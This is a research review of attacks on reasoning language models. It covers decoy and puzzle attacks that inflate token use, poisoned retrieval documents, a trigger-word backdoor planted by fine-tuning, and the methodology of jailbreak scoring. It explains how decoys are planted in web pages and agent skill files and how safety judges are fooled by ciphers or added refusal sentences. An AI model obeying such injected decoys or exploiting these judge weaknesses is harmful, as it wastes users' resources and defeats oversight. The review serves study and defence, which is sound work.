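In February 2025, Kumar, Roh and colleagues published *OVERTHINK*, an attack that plants irrelevant problems, which they call decoys, in material that a model reads while answering someone else's question. The user asks something ordinary, the application fetches the page containing the decoy, and the model works through the decoy before answering. The attacker must be able to edit the page and to query either the target or a similar model while looking for a good decoy. Kumar, Roh and colleagues later added tests on newer models.

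Problems that people find hard don't always make the best decoys. o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a sudoku, compared with 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suspect that models reason longest about tasks with many small steps that they can check, since each check can lead them to go back and try again. Most of their experiments used Markov decision processes, which are problems about choosing actions for their long-term reward. Solving them takes a lot of simple arithmetic.

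The planted text also has to give the model a believable reason to solve the decoy. When the reason was weak, the model sometimes called the task inappropriate and answered the user's question without solving the decoy.

The largest test used a generic decoy, written without knowledge of the page or the question. The test covered nine models and three datasets: 100 factual questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD, and 150 reasoning puzzles from MuSR, including murder mysteries. The table shows average reasoning tokens before and after the attack for five of the models.

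| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |

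The best-known figure, 46×, is so high mainly because o1 normally needs only 160 tokens for a SQuAD question. The decoy added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on all three datasets, which costs about seven cents per query at $10 per million tokens.

Accuracy on FreshQA never changed by more than five percentage points, but on the murder mysteries it fell by 2 to 14 points for eight of the nine models. The attack is therefore harder to notice on simple factual questions than on questions that need reasoning.

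A decoy tailored to the page lengthened reasoning more. On 50 FreshQA questions, it raised GPT-5's reasoning from about 560 tokens to 15,500, or 27.7×, without reducing accuracy. Decoys developed on one model also worked on others, but the size of the effect varied. A decoy developed on o1 multiplied DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 12, slightly more than one developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself. A decoy developed on o1-mini multiplied o1's reasoning by only 2.9.

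Kumar and colleagues also attacked coding agents by planting decoys in code, README files, and skill files, which contain instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skill files worked best, raising reasoning from 186 to 795 tokens in Codex, from 225 to 622 in Claude Code, and from 722 to 9,175 in OpenCode, which ran Kimi K2.6. The last increase, 12.7×, is the largest in the paper's detailed results, although its abstract gives 17×. All the finished programs passed their tests.

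Counting only reasoning tokens understates how much extra output the attack caused for the first two agents. Their non-reasoning output roughly quadrupled because they wrote extra files to solve the decoy.

Newer models were no more resistant than older ones. Under the generic attack, GPT-5 used 3,610 tokens and o3-mini used 2,180, although both normally needed about 560. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Better reasoning may make a model more likely to finish a long calculation that it comes across.

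### Short puzzles that take a long time to answer

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets the provider directly with short puzzles that an attacker sends from ordinary subscription accounts. The attacker needs no access to the target model's internals, but does need an open-weight reasoning model and the hardware to train with it.

Searching for such puzzles by trial and error gets slower as it succeeds, because the model takes longer to answer stronger puzzles. On a distilled DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, the weakest of seven test puzzles took 23 seconds to answer and the strongest took 191. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from the model's activations just after it reads the puzzle, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the real length, both on new puzzles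 and on a different model.

The correlation is moderate, but it was enough to guide the training of a puzzle-writing model. Early activations therefore seem to carry information about how long the reasoning will be, as well as about refusal, which Ri and colleagues predicted in a similar way.

Liu and colleagues measure success with an amplification ratio:

amplification = (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ prompt tokens

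Their shortest puzzles averaged 60 tokens and produced 17,096 tokens of output across ten models, an output-to-input ratio of about 287. OverThink's multiples compare the reasoning on a question with and without the attack, so the two measures aren't comparable. Even without an attack, a ten-token question that gets a 1,000-token response has an output-to-input ratio of 100.

Comparing the output with that of ordinary requests is more informative:

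| Prompts | Average output tokens |
|---|---|
| Simple factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 |
| Trick questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 |
| Mathematics contest problems (AIME 2024) | 11,926 |
| ReasoningBomb, longer puzzles | 18,759 |

The trained attack produced only 57% more output than contest problems that anyone can copy from the internet. Most of the danger therefore comes from selling unlimited hard reasoning at a fixed price, and training an attack adds somewhat to that danger.

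Output length also varied by model. On the longer puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 24,701 tokens and Gemini 3 wrote 21,646, but GPT-5 wrote 6,783. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which answer without extended reasoning, wrote 4,148 and 2,688, so the extended reasoning accounts for most of the tokens.

Each team found the other's attack much weaker than its own. In Liu and colleagues' tests, OverThink produced 7,928 tokens on average. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on o1, ReasoningBomb made the reasoning 1.12 times as long, while OverThink made it 14.6 times as long. Both results may be right, because the attacks have different uses. ReasoningBomb's puzzles are meant to be the user's whole request, and a model given a separate question can answer it without solving a puzzle.

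### Broken problems and contradictory documents

Models also tend to reason for a long time about problems that have no consistent answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Inducing Overthink* with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. They split school and competition mathematics problems into premises and a final question. The search removed premises or swapped parts between problems, and kept the versions that produced the longest and most hesitant responses. It needed only about 60 queries per model and no access to the model's internals.

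The paper's headline increase of 26.1× compares the longest responses from one model on one dataset. DeepSeek-R1's longest response to the normal MATH problems had 467 tokens, and its longest under attack had 12,206. Its average rose almost as much, from 355 to 8,817. The averages for Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same dataset rose only 3.6 to 4.2 times. A much simpler method, used in an earlier set of problems, was to remove a premise by hand. That had already raised DeepSeek-R1's average to 4,323, about half the average the automated search produced.

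The baseline also varies between experiments. On normal problems from SVAMP, an easier collection, DeepSeek-R1 averages 202 tokens in the main experiment and 685 in the transfer experiment. The same output length would therefore give a multiple about three times as large against the lower baseline. In the transfer experiment, problems developed on the small Qwen3-14B lengthened the output of the four larger models by 2.3 to 8.1 times.

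*CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) brought contradictions into retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and give the best matches to the model. The attacker can query the system and add documents to the collection, such as a publicly editable wiki. Each poisoned document must match the user's question closely enough for the search to select it. It contains plausible claims that cannot all be true, and the model repeatedly tries to reconcile them.

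The researchers tested five commercial models on 200 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with one poisoned document per question. The attack multiplied reasoning length by between 5.3 (GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, from 970 tokens to 5,164) and 24.7 (Qwen-Plus on HotpotQA, from 2,252 to 55,665). At $10 per million tokens, the extra Qwen-Plus reasoning would cost about 53 cents per question, far more than a generic OverThink decoy would add.

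Accuracy went up in every case, for example from 50% to 75% for DeepSeek-R1 on HotpotQA. The poisoned documents may have contained useful facts, since each was written for a particular question. This tailoring is also the main limit on the attack, because an attacker poisoning a retrieval system this way has to guess what users will ask, whereas a generic decoy works for any question that leads to the page.

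### A weakness planted in training

*BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) considers a scenario in which an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model to reason for longer than it should whenever a request contains a hidden trigger. The attacker shares the model on a public platform, and a developer downloads it and builds a service on it. The attacker then sends the service requests containing the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so routine tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

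The attacker can control how much extra reasoning the model does by repeating the trigger, a rare word. The training examples pair one repetition with one redundant round of checking, and two repetitions with two rounds. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B produced 322 reasoning tokens with one repetition and 417 with two, compared with about 137 for a model fine-tuned on clean data. Across five models and three datasets, the increase was roughly two to six times.

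The average length of these traces never exceeded 900 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. The demonstration shows that an attacker can plant and control the behaviour, but not that it would cost the victim much money. Accuracy also often improved. On Math-500, the two-repetition trigger raised DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy from 45% to 76%. The fine-tuning data contained mostly short solutions, so the supposedly redundant checking probably restored some reasoning that the model needed.

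### Token budgets and caching

A provider can limit the damage by capping the length of each response. Liu and colleagues simulated this on a server with eight GPUs, where ReasoningBomb puzzles made up 10% of the requests.

| Response cap (tokens) | Normal requests served per minute, no attack | Normal requests served per minute, under attack | Computing time spent on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
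| 4K | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27% |
| 8K | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43% |
| 16K | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57% |
| 32K | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64% |

Reducing the cap from 32K to 4K cut the loss of normal service from 50% to 29%. About ten percentage points of each loss come from the experiment's design, in which the puzzles replaced normal requests instead of adding to them. The simulation probably also exaggerates the attacker's share of computing time. Its normal requests were short factual questions, and its server handled one request at a time, while commercial servers process many together.

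A tight cap also hurts users who ask hard questions. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 18,136 tokens for the AIME contest problems, so a 16K cap would cut off some solutions and a 4K cap would cut off most. Liu and colleagues warn about this but do not measure how much each cap would reduce accuracy.

Reasoning-effort settings are less restrictive than a cap, but they also do less to limit an attack. Under the OverThink attack, o1 used 10,180 tokens at high effort and 4,940 at low effort, which was still 14 times the normal number for low effort.

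Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside text, so that a decoy in a web page could not raise it. They have not tested this, and it would not stop an attacker who puts the puzzle in the question itself. Against that attacker, a provider could limit each account by tokens instead of messages, which would remove much of the advantage a flat-rate subscription gives the attacker.

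Cutting reasoning short can also affect safety, as the prefill attacks on gpt-oss with empty reasoning showed. A service that stops a trace early should therefore first make sure the model has considered whether to help.

The usual kind of caching stores the calculations from reading a prompt, so when an attacker repeats the prompt, the model still has to regenerate its reasoning. This saves almost nothing for a ReasoningBomb puzzle with 60 input tokens and 17,096 output tokens, because the prompt is only 0.35% of the total. Storing complete answers would save much more, but only for repeated questions.

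ReasoningBomb's training also rewards variety, which makes caching even less useful. Without this reward, the attacking model wrote nearly the same puzzle every time. The reward lowered the average similarity between puzzles from 0.99 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. No experiment measured how much money either kind of caching would save during an attack.

### Filtering requests and retrieved text

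Standard safety filters did nothing against OverThink. Kumar and colleagues tried Llama Guard and two other products, and none flagged the decoys.

Filters built to spot overthinking attacks did little better against ReasoningBomb. Liu and colleagues combined a test for unnatural text with a GPT-4o judge, which looked for attempts to cause excessive reasoning and read the first 2,000 tokens of the output. Together, they caught 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's puzzles and flagged 1.1% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, so they barely distinguished the two. The same filters caught all the attacks from two older methods, which used gibberish or very long prompts.

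An application that reads web pages can also clean the text before passing it to the reasoning model. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o either remove everything irrelevant to the user's question or paraphrase the page. They tested both defences on MuSR, where the model normally used 540 reasoning tokens and answered 60% of the questions correctly.

| Defence | Generic decoy: tokens | Generic decoy: accuracy | Tailored decoy: tokens | Tailored decoy: accuracy |
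|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,710 | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | 3,030 | 0% | – | – |
| Filtering | – | – | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 250 | 50% | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed completely on the generic decoy. It seems to have kept the decoy and removed the story the user was asking about. Paraphrasing worked much better, bringing the reasoning below its normal length, but it lowered accuracy by ten points.

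Of the attacks in these experiments, the tailored decoy is the closest to an adaptive one. The attacker ties it to facts that the user needs, so a filter that removes the decoy may also remove those facts. Filtering brought the reasoning back to normal, but accuracy fell to 30% (the paper's text says 40%).

These accuracy figures are rough. One model scores 60% normally and 100% under attack, which suggests a very small sample. The filters were also not run on clean pages, so the filtering itself may cause some of the lost accuracy, and that loss would affect users even without an attack.

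### Detecting reasoning that has gone wrong

Early-stopping methods track a model's confidence as it reasons and end the trace when further reasoning seems unnecessary. They can save tokens on easy questions, but stopping too soon cuts off useful reasoning on hard ones. They may also work poorly against decoys, because a model that treats the decoy as a second problem to solve still has reasoning left to do.

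In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, proposed a detector called RADAR that tries to separate useful reasoning from waste. It sorts reasoning into direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and endless loops. To do so, it tracks how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output, and whether the same words attract similar attention in both:

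similarity = 1 − ½ × Σ |q_P(v) − q_G(v)|

Here q_P(v) is the share of the prompt's attention that goes to word v, q_G(v) is the same share within the generated text, and the sum covers words that appear in both. If two words each get half the attention in the prompt, but 90% and 10% in the output, the similarity is 1 − ½ × (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.6. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for useful reflection, but 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection.

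The detector classified 89.8% of traces correctly, averaged over five open-weight models. It often gave a warning well before the repetition began. On problems with a missing premise, its confidence reached 50% after about 450 tokens and 90% after about 1,600, while the repetition began after about 4,400.

When RADAR detects a problem, it shifts the model's attention back towards the normal pattern. This reduced the share of attacks that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2%, so most of the attacks that succeeded without RADAR still worked. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 67.5% to 71.5% on average, and fell on only one model, by 0.8 points.

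The researchers compared RADAR with two other defences on a distilled Llama model. One, AUSteer, adjusts the model's activations, and the other forbids the model from repeating any sequence of three tokens. The ordinary tasks included graduate-level science questions.

| Defence | Attacks that ended in a loop | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| RADAR | 40.0% | 65.6% |
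| AUSteer | 37.3% | 66.4% |
| Blocking repeated sequences | 0.0% | 58.4% |

AUSteer did slightly better than RADAR on both measures. Blocking repetition stopped every loop, as it does almost by definition, but it lowered accuracy by eight points, probably because legitimate solutions often repeat names and expressions. A model can also still ramble without repeating itself. The researchers report loop rates for these defences, but not the tokens or money saved.

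RADAR needs access to the model's attention weights, so a provider could use it but a company that rents the model through an API could not. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works, or against planted decoys. Decoys could be especially hard for it to detect, because a model that solves a long, well-posed problem step by step is doing what it would do for a legitimate user, and its attention may look normal.

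## How is a successful attack scored when reasoning is long or hidden?

Two reasonable scoring rules can give different results for the same attack because they measure different parts of the model's output. If an open-weight model writes a workable plan for a harmful request in its reasoning trace and then refuses in its answer, Struppek and colleagues would count the attack as a success. Ye and colleagues, who scored the reply, would count it as a failure.

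Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. They liken this to calling a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. Two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity, and if the judge and the test requests measure that quantity accurately.

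### Where studies draw the line

Some judges give a yes-or-no verdict, while others give a grade that counts as a success if it passes a threshold set by the researchers. One of the two judges used by Struppek and colleagues grades a reply's helpfulness to the attacker from 0 to 5, and a grade of at least 4 counts as a success. In their tests on closed models, Chen and colleagues counted any StrongREJECT score above 0.1 out of 1. A reply with a few vague hints could meet the second threshold but not the first.

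How partial compliance is scored can change a result just as much. Brůna and colleagues count only full hits, including replies that turn into a refusal after giving enough harmful material. Counting partial hits as well would have raised DeepSeek's rate under the simplest prefill from 19% to 41%.

Averaging grades can hide a serious failure. *Chain of Risk* (2026) grades the reasoning trace and the answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no violation) to 5, and reports both the mean and the worst grade. If a trace gets a 5 on one principle and a 1 on the other 19, its mean is (5 + 19) ÷ 20, or 1.2, which is close to the grade for no violation.

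Whether the judge sees the attacker's own text also matters. Both prefill studies removed that text before judging, but the remaining text may start mid-sentence, which makes it harder to interpret.

The table compares the rules behind some of the main results.

| Study | Text scored | Judge | Needed for success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues (H-CoT) | Reply | ChatGPT model for the harm rating | A criminal plan, not just advice on prevention | Each attempt counted separately |
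| Ye and colleagues (CoT Forgery) | Reply | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The requested information | One forgery per request, never revised |
| Zhao and colleagues (Chain-of-Thought Hijacking) | Reply | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A jailbreak under JailbreakBench's judging rules | Search that refines the prompt |
| Liang and colleagues (AutoRAN) | Reply | The attacking model, then outside judges | At least 7 out of 10 from the attacking model | Up to ten |
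| Struppek and colleagues (prefill) | Trace and answer, without the prefill | Two guard models | Strong help according to both | Best of five per strategy |
| Brůna and colleagues (prefill) | New text only | DeepSeek V4 Flash | A full hit | One |

### One attempt or the best of many?

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

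1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. One paper could therefore report a 10% success rate and another 65% for the same attack on the same model.

The calculation assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed on every request, which it rarely is. Suppose an attack always works on 10% of requests and never works on the rest. Its average chance per attempt is still 10%, but it succeeds on only 10% of requests however many times it is tried. For a given average, differences between requests can only lower the final rate, so 65% is the most an attack could reach after ten attempts.

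Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests that resist every attempt shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. A success rate measured with n attempts then gives an estimate for a larger number N:

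rate(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − rate(n)) × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many requests have a very low chance of success, and the researchers estimate it from the data. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%, within 1,000. In their tests, using results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000 gave an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

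They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes to the prompt did worse than a trained attack called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but did better by the fifteenth.

The beta curve doesn't fit every attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests worked on nearly every attempt and many others rarely did, which a single beta curve couldn't represent. Many requests never worked in 100 attempts, and the data can't show whether more attempts would succeed.

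### How precise is 94 out of 100?

A success rate from a small set of requests also has a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n requests, a standard 95% confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Chain-of-Thought Hijacking succeeded on 94 of 100 requests to Claude 4 Sonnet (95% confidence interval 87.5% to 97.2%) and 99 of 100 to Gemini 2.5 Pro (94.6% to 99.8%). The intervals overlap, so the results are weak evidence that Gemini was more vulnerable. Even zero successes in 100 requests would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.6%.

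These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling requests, not errors by the judge, which can be much larger.

### How judges go wrong

The crudest method is to search a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the attack as a success if none appear. This can score an evasive or meaningless reply the same as a harmful one, as Peng and colleagues' cipher results showed.

Classifiers and model judges read the content, but they make different mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that people agree with, and recall is the share of replies people labeled harmful that the judge catches. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate each judge would report for the same replies.

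| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The three general models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so stronger model judges may do much better. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), two cybersecurity PhD students labelled 279 conversations by hand. On these, gpt-oss-20b had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86%, compared with 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen3-8B. Switching between judges that all look reasonable could therefore change a result considerably.

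Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. For HarmBench's classifier this gives 53% × 0.835, or 44%, close to the human figure. But this correction is accurate only if real successes are about as common as in the sample used to measure the precision. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies in Gao's data. If an attack really worked 5% of the time, the classifier would report about 20%, and Gao's correction would only lower this to 17%. Precision therefore has to be measured with human labels on the attack under study.

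Refusals mixed with harmful text also mislead judges. When Gao added one sentence of refusal before text that the model judges had correctly labeled harmful, 39% to 88% of their verdicts flipped to harmless. The added sentence almost never changed the verdict of HarmBench's classifier, although a search using the classifier's weights found strings that fooled it in 21 of 30 cases. In *MetaBreak* (2025), the SORRY-Bench judge missed answers that gave harmful content and then suddenly refused to continue. Attacks on reasoning models often produce such mixed text, because a trace may discuss refusing before the model complies, and a prefilled model may comply before it refuses.

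When an attack disguises a request, the model may also give a useful answer to the disguised version that doesn't help with the attacker's original goal. A judge can detect this only if it has the original request, and researchers still have to decide whether harmful advice that differs from what the attacker requested counts as a success. One of Struppek and colleagues' judges has a separate category for such advice.

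### False successes add up

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, a model that never complies still has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on four open-weight models, kept the outputs that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437, or 22%, harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) In one comparison, an attack that samples up to 10,000 variants per request had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

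The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced subset and found that they did little better than guessing. One of them was HarmBench's classifier, which was right 90% of the time in Gao's study. The two results are compatible because Schwinn and colleagues only labelled outputs that one judge had already scored as successful attacks, which removed most of the easily classified plain refusals. The judges' low accuracy therefore applies to difficult cases, but how impressive a new attack looks depends on those cases.

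Using several judges has limited benefit, since in the same study they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Struppek and colleagues require both judges to agree, which should remove some false successes but not those caused by a weakness the judges share. Their control of 115 attempts without a prefill is a useful further check because it gives the judges just as many opportunities to err.

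### What long and hidden traces add

A harmful passage is harder to find in a long trace than in a short answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, classifiers that developers use to block harmful text, on 5,000 combinations of request, trace and answer. The average F1 score was 76% for requests, 71% for answers and 66% for traces. On traces, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 80% and Qwen3Guard scored 76%. Struppek and colleagues used both as judges in the large prefill study, although they gave gpt-oss-safeguard their own policy.

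Three large language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote, so these scores partly measure agreement with other models. The gap between traces and answers is also modest, but scores dropped much more when requests were encoded. The best guard model's score on traces fell from 84% to 39% when the attacker used a cipher or similar code, so guard models may judge such attacks poorly.

Giving a whole reasoning trace a single score makes it harder to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), which proposes safety training for separate segments of the reasoning, warns that even one score per segment can miss a brief unsafe step.

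Token limits affect what the judge sees. Struppek and colleagues limited outputs on harmful requests to 4,096 tokens, and Wu and colleagues allowed 6,000. Both limits are far below the tens of thousands of tokens that Chain-of-Thought Hijacking can produce. If the limit cuts off a trace, there is no answer to score. Researchers who count this as a failed attack will underestimate the success of attacks that need long reasoning, and those who score the unfinished trace will miss any later refusal. Gao's judges read only the first 512 tokens of each reply, which for a reasoning model might not include any of the answer.

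On most closed models, outside researchers can score only a summary of the trace, which can leave out a harmful step. A low success rate might mean that the model's reasoning was safe, or only that outside researchers couldn't read it. *HarmThoughts* (2026) points out that answers that look similarly safe can follow very different reasoning.

Whether harmful hidden reasoning should count as a success depends on the threat. An attacker who wants instructions gains nothing from a trace that stays hidden. But an agent can act on its plans before it writes a final answer. Mia and colleagues found that filtering the final response could leave unsafe planning, memory and tool use in place, and they recommend measuring these separately.

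### Harmful reasoning behind an unchanged answer

*Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Wang and Wang, April 2026) describes an attack that targets the reasoning trace. The user asks an ordinary question, such as one from a medical exam, and the attack inserts harmful content into the reasoning but leaves the answer unchanged. Anyone who checks only the answer will miss the harmful material that a student or patient sees when reading the explanation.

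A small model first works through the question and picks harmful themes that fit the solution's logic, so that they don't change the answer. The attack then adds instructions that appeal to authority and present the harmful content as part of a legitimate review.

The researchers tested the attack on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Max and o4-mini, with 100 questions from each of five collections. GPT-4o checked whether the answer still had the same meaning and graded the harm in the reasoning from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if the answer's meaning was unchanged and the grade was above 1. The success rate averaged 83.6% and ranged from 65% for o4-mini on legal questions to 96% for DeepSeek-R1 on medical ones.

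The scoring was generous, counting any grade above the lowest as a success. The average harm score was about 3.1. Wang and Wang also made three attempts at each question and reported the most harmful success. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of only about 45% per attempt would produce 83.6% over three. Wang and Wang say they took the best-of-three rule from the H-CoT paper by Kuo and colleagues, but that paper's main results count every attempt separately.

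Still, the rule doesn't pass every attack. Under the same scoring, H-CoT succeeded on at most 6% of questions to o4-mini, though it was designed to produce harmful answers, not harmful reasoning. The o4-mini result is also harder to interpret because the model's raw trace is hidden, so GPT-4o must have graded a summary or steps written out in the visible reply.

This attack counts as successful only if the final answer stays unchanged and harmless, so a judge that reads only the answer would have given it a success rate of about zero. This is a clear reason to score the reasoning trace wherever users can read it.

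### Are jailbroken answers correct?

Schwinn and colleagues' annotators counted instructions as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, because the annotators were measuring whether the model tried to comply. Checking whether dangerous instructions work takes expertise, and testing them may be unsafe.

Nikolić and colleagues got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to seem to be about something dangerous. To check that the rewording hadn't spoiled a problem, they swapped the dangerous items for harmless ones such as unicorns and kept the problem only if the model could solve that version.

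Accuracy here is measured only on the questions that the model answered. Suppose a jailbreak gets answers to 90 of 100 questions, and 45 of those answers are correct. The success rate is 90%, but accuracy among the answers is 50%. If the original model gets 80% right, the relative drop in accuracy is (80 − 50) ÷ 80, or 37.5%.

This loss varied greatly between attacks with similar success rates. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliance caused little loss, while PAIR, which has another model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, caused some of the largest losses. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that an attacker gets the model's full ability.

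The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of task. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Claude models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on difficult science questions that need reasoning, but by 12.0% on questions that mostly test knowledge of biology. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also tended to reduce accuracy more. The link to reasoning is tentative because the tests used only five sets of questions. If it holds, attackers who need a model to reason through a problem will lose more accuracy than those who only want facts.

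Neither study focused on attacks that forge or prolong a model's reasoning. The same method would suit these attacks well, since a long puzzle might distract a model from the attacker's task as well as from its safety rules.

### What to report with a success rate

Gao recommends publishing the judge's precision and recall on human-labelled examples from the same data, and testing whether harmless additions can fool the judge. Schwinn and colleagues advise collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. For attacks on reasoning models, readers also need to know:

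- which requests the researchers used, how they chose them, and how often the model complies without an attack
- the exact model version, reasoning effort and token limit, and how many outputs were cut off
- whether the judge read the full trace, a summary or only the answer, with separate success rates for the trace and the answer where possible
- whether the judge saw the original request and any text that the attacker had injected
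- the judge's instructions, the threshold for success, and the treatment of partial compliance and late refusals
- the number of attempts per request, the success rate for a single attempt, and whether the attack used the judge's feedback to improve its prompts
- the number of successes and requests behind each percentage, with a confidence interval
- how accurate the model's answers are under the same attack on questions that have known answers

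## Are reasoning models easier to jailbreak than models that answer directly?

Some reasoning models are much easier to jailbreak than similar models that answer directly, and others are much harder. The result depends on the model's training and the attack. Most published comparisons can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other differences between the models.

### What a fair comparison needs

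Ideally, the two models being compared would share a base model and safety training, and differ only in whether they reason before answering. In most published pairs, the base model or the safety training differs too. The attack, the number of attempts and the judge also have to match. Researchers also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

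Some models let the user switch reasoning off, which makes it possible to split the difference into two parts. Let A be the attack success rate, R the reasoning model and D the model that answers directly:

A(R, on) − A(D) = [A(R, on) − A(R, off)] + [A(R, off) − A(D)]

The first bracket is the effect of writing a trace, and the second is the effect of everything else, including the training that taught the model to reason. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of requests to D, 45% to R with reasoning off, and 50% to R with reasoning on. The reasoning model is 20 points worse, but only 5 of those points come from the trace, so switching off reasoning would still leave it 15 points worse than D.

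### Three pairs of models

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, ran 35 automated attack tests, called probes, on three pairs of open-weight models. Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the others. This small gap hides large differences between types of attack:

| Attack | Probes | Direct models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
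| Tree of attacks (TAP): another model writes, tests and prunes jailbreak prompts | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffix: a string added to the end of a request | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| "DAN" role-play: the model plays a character without rules | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes in the output | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Generic prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
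| Cross-site scripting: code that runs in a visitor's browser | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The overall result depends on the mix of probes. DAN prompts make up nearly half of them, while the two attacks on which reasoning models did worst have one probe each. If all seven categories count equally, the averages are 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others, so the reasoning models' advantage disappears.

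The results for those two attacks also differ sharply between pairs:

| Pair | TAP: direct | TAP: reasoning | Suffix: direct | Suffix: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 81.5% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and QwQ-32B | 40.7% | 81.5% | 0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Nemotron Super 49B | 48.1% | 25.9% | 23.1% | 0% |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models try to interpret everything in the prompt, including a strange suffix that other models ignore. That doesn't explain the opposite pattern in the Llama pair. The samples are also small. All the TAP figures are multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine prompts with three responses each.

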